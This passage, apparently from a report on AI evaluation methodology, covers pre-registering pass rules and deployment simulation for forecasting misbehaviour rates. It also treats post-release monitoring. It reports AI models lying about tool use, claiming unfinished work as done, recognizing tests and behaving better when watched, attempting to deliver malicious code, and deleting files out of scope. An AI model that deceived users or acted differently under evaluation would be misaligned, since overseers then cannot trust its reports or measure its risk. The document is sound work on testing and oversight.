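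Under the protocol, evaluators register success criteria in whatever form they choose, so they could follow it and still not specify what they will do after an undecided result. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, five reconstructed from existing studies and one made up, so the cases can't show whether registering beforehand would have changed any result.

The framework in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is based on a review of 52 papers and includes pre-registration, pilots and held-out data. But the paper's platform mainly collects information from published documents and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries. Of the results it collected, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. If evaluators often fail to report their settings after a test, many would probably find it hard to commit to them before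 one.

According to PRML's developer, the platform's field for pre-registration was empty for all 635 benchmarks, which may partly reflect how the platform gathers its data. The developer also read 29 case studies from a Singapore testing program that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three. The developer sells a registration tool and so has an interest in such findings, though the notes on each document are public.

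STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, also recommends pre-registration. Carro and colleagues say that STREAM and similar recommendations give few details on how to pre-register.

NIST published its own draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to set objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. PRML's developer says the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to pre-registration, though the announcement doesn't mention pre-registration. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a separate draft, which sets out a method for designing assessments.

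The NIST draft covers automated benchmarks, and the agency plans to publish guidance on other kinds of evaluation later. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. A company that wants to register a pass rule for a red-team test therefore has to adapt advice written for other purposes.

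### Registration in practice

Thomas and colleagues studied a related problem. Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, and they can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. This is a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. They propose finishing the method on existing models, registering it, and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model didn't exist when the method was registered, nobody can have tuned the method to it.

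The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, and the correct answer was always no. In the other, models compared pairs of daily food diaries, and should have found the second day lower in calories about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 14 models, registered the method on March 25, 2026, and then tested six models released later. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to find the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

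Across all 20 models, 17 of the 23 successful hacks on the reviews (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 on the diaries (72.7%). Seven hacks had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration. In the registered test, six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after registration.

The 53% threshold is low, however, since tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach it 31% of the time. Even so, 140 of the 184 diary tests with usable results in the published table (76%) stayed below it. A combination that had just worked was therefore about as likely to fail on the next model as any other combination. Many of the hacks probably worked by luck, which registration guards against. The study is weaker evidence that registration would stop a deliberate bias strong enough to work on every model.

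The results for Grok 4.20 make a better case for registration. Five of the 22 combinations of task and method crossed the thresholds on that model, so a researcher who had waited for it without registering anything could have picked any of them. A researcher who had registered a hack that worked on GPT-5.4 would most likely have had no passing result.

The company can borrow the idea by registering its test while the new assistant is still in training. It would have to specify in advance which build it will test, such as the first one the engineers submit for release. Otherwise, the engineers could submit several builds and let the company choose among them.

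An experiment can also depart from its registered plan. Marincat's September 2026 preprint, *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, reports a registered experiment on 60 small systems built around a language model. Marincat fixed the code and decision rules first, recorded the hashes of 38 files and had a public archive, Software Heritage, take a dated copy. The plan allowed no final evaluation until all 60 systems had finished training. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 evaluations took place before the last system had finished training.

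This mattered when an automatic check halted the analysis because a file listed 1,224 expected cases for one of the tests, but the evaluation had used 2,448. Marincat corrected the file, published the correction and, 33 seconds later, started the program that gave the verdict. By then the early results were no longer secret, and Marincat states in the preprint that the correction was not made blind to them.

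The breach probably didn't change the verdict. The fixed code implied 2,448 cases whatever the results were, and in the main comparison all 12 pairs of systems beat the required margin of 0.20 by at least 0.19. But Marincat's previous study scored 0.6988 against a threshold of 0.70, which Marincat still reports as a formal failure, and an early look at results that close could easily have affected a decision.

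The order of events came to light because the files were timestamped. Other records, including those from the checks on the rented computers, no longer exist. The company should therefore not rely on an instruction to wait. Instead, its testing firm can encrypt the grades as the software produces them and keep the key until the last run is complete.

### Objections to registration

One objection is that registration can lock in a bad test. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes how this nearly happened in a study of models that write software tests. The study had fixed its criteria in advance, but a limit on output length silently cut off the wordier model's replies. This produced a false but enormous advantage for using a second model from a different provider ($p = 9.5\times10^{-66}$). The advantage disappeared after a critical review of the finished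 analysis caught the fault. Another review found that the arms of the experiment had started from different sets of tests, so Otterson registered a second experiment without that flaw.

The company's grader could have a similar fault. If it reads only the first part of a long transcript, it will miss a file deletion near the end, and the assistant will pass even though the rule was registered in advance. The known failures that the testing firm mixes in can reveal this fault if some of them occur late in a run.

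If the evaluators find a fault before anyone sees the results, they can correct the plan with a dated amendment. If they find it later, they should void the test and run a new one on new families. This is expensive, but otherwise a company could search for faults only when its assistant had failed. A dated amendment doesn't prove that a change was justified. For example, PRML's developer had set a deadline for the project to find its first serious user. In August 2026, the developer recorded a two-month extension on the funding page and noted that more kinds of user would now count. Readers can see that the target became easier and judge the reasons.

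Another objection is that engineers can train an assistant to meet published criteria. This is mostly a reason to keep the tasks secret. Knowing that the limit is 1 in 1,000 and that the test has 7,000 runs doesn't help anyone pass it, and the company should train its assistant to avoid whatever meets the published definition of a failure. A list of mechanisms or the grader's instructions would be more useful to someone who wanted to pass without improving the assistant. The company can publish the limit, the number of runs and the pass rule, and register the rest confidentially with a hash. It should also set a date for releasing the confidential part, when the families will no longer be needed.

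An assurance firm made a more practical complaint, telling PRML's developer that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. That may well be enough for the firm and its client, but it doesn't help customers or regulators who can't see the plan unless the firm will confirm the plan's date and the number of attempts.

The most important finding may be one that nobody planned for. Suppose the assistant passes with two failures, both of which came after it had lost its connection to a server. The evaluators can still report this as exploratory analysis, meaning analysis they thought of after seeing the data, and the company's reviewers can withhold the release because of it. But nobody can use such a finding to turn a fail into a pass. With enough ways to divide up 7,000 runs, somebody will always find a group of tasks on which the assistant did well, or an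 innocent explanation for the third failure. To follow up on the finding, the evaluators should write a family about lost connections, register it, and test the assistant again.

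## Checking the estimate against deployment

Suppose the assistant passes its registered test and the company releases it. The upper bound from the test applies only under the test's conditions. Customers may bring different tasks, and real servers may respond differently from test copies. The assistant may also have recognized the test and behaved better than it will in deployment. More runs of the same test can't reveal these differences, because they repeat the same conditions.

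Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured how much the inputs matter. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these responses with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The estimates were fairly accurate for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected to tools and longer tasks. A few extreme misses can produce an average that large. Still, about two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so a model had little chance to mishandle a long task.

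### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reduce these differences by testing a new model on recent conversations with its predecessor. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
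3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Freeze a grader for each kind, old or new. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step treats the failure rate estimated in testing as a forecast and compares it with the rate measured in deployment, which can show that the forecast was wrong. Because the same graders produce both rates, their errors partly cancel in the comparison. But if the graders miss a kind of deception in both testing and deployment, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

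The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are from GPT-5.4, for which the researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven of these are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

### Three registered hypotheses

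The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 and fixed their final forecasts on April 20, 2026. By then, GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks, and the researchers had improved the simulation after the model's release. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but readers cannot verify this because OpenAI already had the data.

An earlier registration is dated March 6, which was before the release according to the paper. But the measurement window opened on March 12, seven days after release, which would put the release on March 5. Time zones may explain the difference. The April forecasts came after the release either way.

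To score a forecast rate $p$ for one behaviour, the researchers used the number of cases $K$ that the grader found in $N$ real responses:

$$\text{loss}(p)=-\frac1N\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

The loss is low when the observed count is likely under the forecast. Common behaviours carry the most weight, so forecasting half the true rate adds about 100 times as much loss at 300 cases per 100,000 responses as at 3. A forecast of zero would have infinite loss if even one case appeared, so the researchers calculated rates from counts as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$.

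The first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The results didn't support it ($p=0.66$). The simulation had the lower loss on 11 of the 20 behaviours but a slightly higher loss on average. A few behaviours show why:

| Behaviour, cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
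| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Fabricated facts are so common that this behaviour alone determines the result of the comparison. Without it, the simulation would have had the lower average loss.

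The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast based on difficult prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI had been using tests with such prompts for its release decisions. The simulation did better on six of the nine behaviours for which both forecasts existed. To test the average difference, the researchers reversed the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible combinations. In 24 of them, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did, which gives $p=0.047$.

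The difficult prompts were a fairly weak opponent. To convert their failure rates into rates for real use, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to just three points, one for each earlier model. The p-value also needs care, because the researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was in the difficult-prompt forecasts, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them made both results less favourable to the simulation:

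| Version of the analysis | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of March 6 | $p=0.64$ | $p=0.13$ |
| Forecasts of April 20 | $p=0.20$ | $p=0.006$ |
| After the corrections | $p=0.66$ | $p=0.047$ |

Williams and colleagues say that the final result for the second hypothesis should not count as confirmatory. They were right to make the corrections, and they publish all three versions, so readers can see what changed.

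The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in at least 0.00286% of responses, or about 1 in 35,000. This threshold comes from the size of the sample. The researchers assumed that their audit would find every new kind with at least ten cases in the 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each could have only a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than ten cases:

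$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta)<10\big]\le\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

The smallest rate that satisfies this is 0.00286%, which produces 20 cases on average. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted. But nobody has shown that the audit finds every kind with ten cases. In a retrospective study of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the one new misbehaviour known from these releases, but that behaviour was relatively common. If the audit needed 100 cases to detect a misbehaviour, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%.

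The researchers also checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of change across all the releases they studied. Where the rate of a disallowed-content behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but on only three of the other nine. The result for the 11 behaviours is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting behaviours that changed guarantees that a forecast of no change does badly, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

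### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the company's forecast of 0.1 failures per 1,000 tasks were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be 2.1 per 1,000, twice the company's limit.

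To locate the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. Any difference in failure rates between real use and the responses regenerated in GPT-5.4's own conversations must come from the simulated environment, meaning the tools and software around the model. The difference between the two sets of regenerated responses comes from the prefixes, the parts of the conversations that precede the responses. The two errors multiply, and can partly cancel when one raises the estimated failure rate and the other lowers it.

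The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently in the simulation than in real use, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but the repaired version still has to forecast a new release correctly.

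The environment is a harder problem for an assistant that changes files. The company can't let an unreleased assistant repeat last month's tasks on live servers, because the assistant might cause the damage the test is meant to detect. Regenerating only the next message isn't enough either, since the out-of-scope action may come 40 steps later.

Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the date of the task, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model was given the real and simulated versions side by side and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had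 all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That test shows that one model could no longer spot the difference, not that the failure rates are equal. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with the simulated tools, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. The company could do the same with last month's tasks, using disposable copies of its servers where possible and a simulated tool only where no copy exists.

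### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. It can push a measured failure rate either way. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the assistant thinks it is being tested, $r_a$ its failure rate in those runs, and $r_u$ its rate in the others. The test measures

$$R_{\text{test}}=a\,r_a+(1-a)\,r_u.$$

Suppose the assistant recognizes 80% of the test runs as tests and oversteps in 0.2 of every 1,000 of them, and in 3 of every 1,000 of the rest. The measured rate is then 0.76 per 1,000, which is within the limit. If the assistant never suspects a test in deployment, its rate there will be 3 per 1,000. The test can also overstate the deployment rate, because an assistant that takes the servers for a harmless simulation may be more reckless than it would be with a customer's data.

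*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, but its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, and later Anthropic models in 1% or fewer. But the later models also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say with confidence whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognizing the test.

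The company should count a failure in full even if the assistant believed the victim was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring such failures, because in a real incident Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated.

Other evidence mostly links awareness of being tested with better behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct response, but then poured it.

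Experiments that change a model's awareness are more informative. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but changing awareness inside the model had effects that varied in size and direction, so no standard correction exists. Discarding the runs in which the company's assistant mentions a test isn't enough, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models studied.

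Real conversations contain fewer clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's responses in real use, in the simulation and in traditional tests. One of their three measures of awareness was metagaming, or reasoning about how the model is being overseen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The simulated figure in the first row is from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

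| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A detector labels the run a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole run and classified it as a test or real use. It relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

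These results make the simulation much more credible than a traditional test, but they come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and may detect that the earlier answers aren't its own.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this concern in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and which model had written a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The effect is fairly small, and a transcript that looks more like a test does not necessarily change what a model does. The company can check for this problem by running its old assistant through the simulation twice, once on the assistant's own past tasks and once on tasks that began with an even older version.

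Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation was between 76% and 89%. The newest model in each company's range did best, so later models may recognize a simulation that GPT-5.2 classified as ordinary use. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models detect tests unprompted, because a model that can't do so when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the question doesn't inflate the scores and that the model answers honestly, and nobody has tested the second assumption.

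### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require simulating about 30 million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which the evaluators draw more of the risky past conversations and reweight the results, as with the tasks in the shared-folder example. Suppose a classifier can pick out 1% of conversations that account for 90% of these failures. The failure rate in that group is then about 1 in 111,000. If the evaluators draw half of their million conversations from it, they can expect 4.5 failures and have a 99% chance of finding at least one. A tool like OpenAI's LASER, which combines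 simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for evaluation, could do the sorting.

Finding the failure is easier than ruling out others. The other half million conversations represent 99% of the traffic, and even if they contain no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 6 in a million, 60 times the rate of the failure the evaluators were looking for. The evaluators would also need about 50 million past conversations to find half a million in the risky group, unless they drew several responses to each. If the new model has a tool that the old one lacked, past conversations may contain nothing that would prompt its misuse, however the evaluators sample them. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend other tests for such failures, and the company still needs its task families.

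### Watching the assistant after release

In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated from simulations that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in real use. OpenAI had written that it would investigate "more substantial deterioration" in the most important categories, but it did not specify how much deterioration would qualify. Changes to the simulation and the traffic may explain part of the gap, but without a threshold fixed beforehand, nobody can say whether 63.4 was high enough to require action.

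The company can register its alarm level along with the pass rule. Its customers give the assistant 30,000 tasks a month, or about 7,000 a week. The evaluators run the same automated grader as in the test on every task, with the same definition of a failure, and people review each flag. Suppose the forecast for ordinary work was 0.2 failures per 1,000 tasks, or 1.4 a week, and the company sets the alarm at six confirmed failures in one week. If tasks fail independently and the review catches every failure, the alarm works like this:

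| True failures per 1,000 tasks | Expected failures a week | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of an alarm within four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 14% | 46% |
| 1 | 7 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 14 | 99.4% | Practically 100% |

An assistant that fails at the forecast rate would set off a false alarm in about one year out of seven. An assistant that fails at half the limit would often set off the alarm too, which is reasonable because its failure rate is 2.5 times the forecast and the company should find out why.

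Real weekly counts vary more than this calculation allows. Williams and colleagues found that the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that. Before registering the alarm level, the company should therefore check it against weekly counts from its old assistant. Williams and colleagues measured from day 7 to day 21, which suits a test of a forecast, but the company should start counting on the first day because an assistant can delete a lot of files in a week.

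The grader has to stay the same as well. Each week, the evaluators rerun it on a stored set of tasks with known grades and mix some known failures into the new tasks. If its results change, for example because a supplier has updated the model behind it, they correct the grader before comparing rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged tasks to look for kinds of failure nobody anticipated.

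The registered rule for reopening the release decision could then be:

- Six confirmed failures in a week, one irreversible deletion outside the scope, or any out-of-scope action with a mechanism that none of the 30 families covers returns the assistant to a restricted trial by the next working day. Nobody has to prove first that the rate is above the limit.
- Reviewers who don't know the week's count can overturn a grade, but only under the written definition of a failure. If the count drops below six, the alarm ends.
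- Otherwise, the engineers look for the cause. The assistant returns to full use only after it passes a newly registered test on unseen families, including one built from the new failures.
- A new tool, wider permissions or a new version of the underlying model reopens the decision before customers get the change, even if there has been no alarm.
- The company can change the alarm level only for future weeks, with a date and a reason.

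If four weeks pass without an alarm, the company will have reviewed about 28,000 ordinary tasks. If 19 or fewer of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, again assuming that tasks are independent and the review misses no failures. The 30 families alone could not support this claim about ordinary work. The company should publish the forecast next to the observed rate. If the forecast was three times too low, the next one should allow for an error at least that large.
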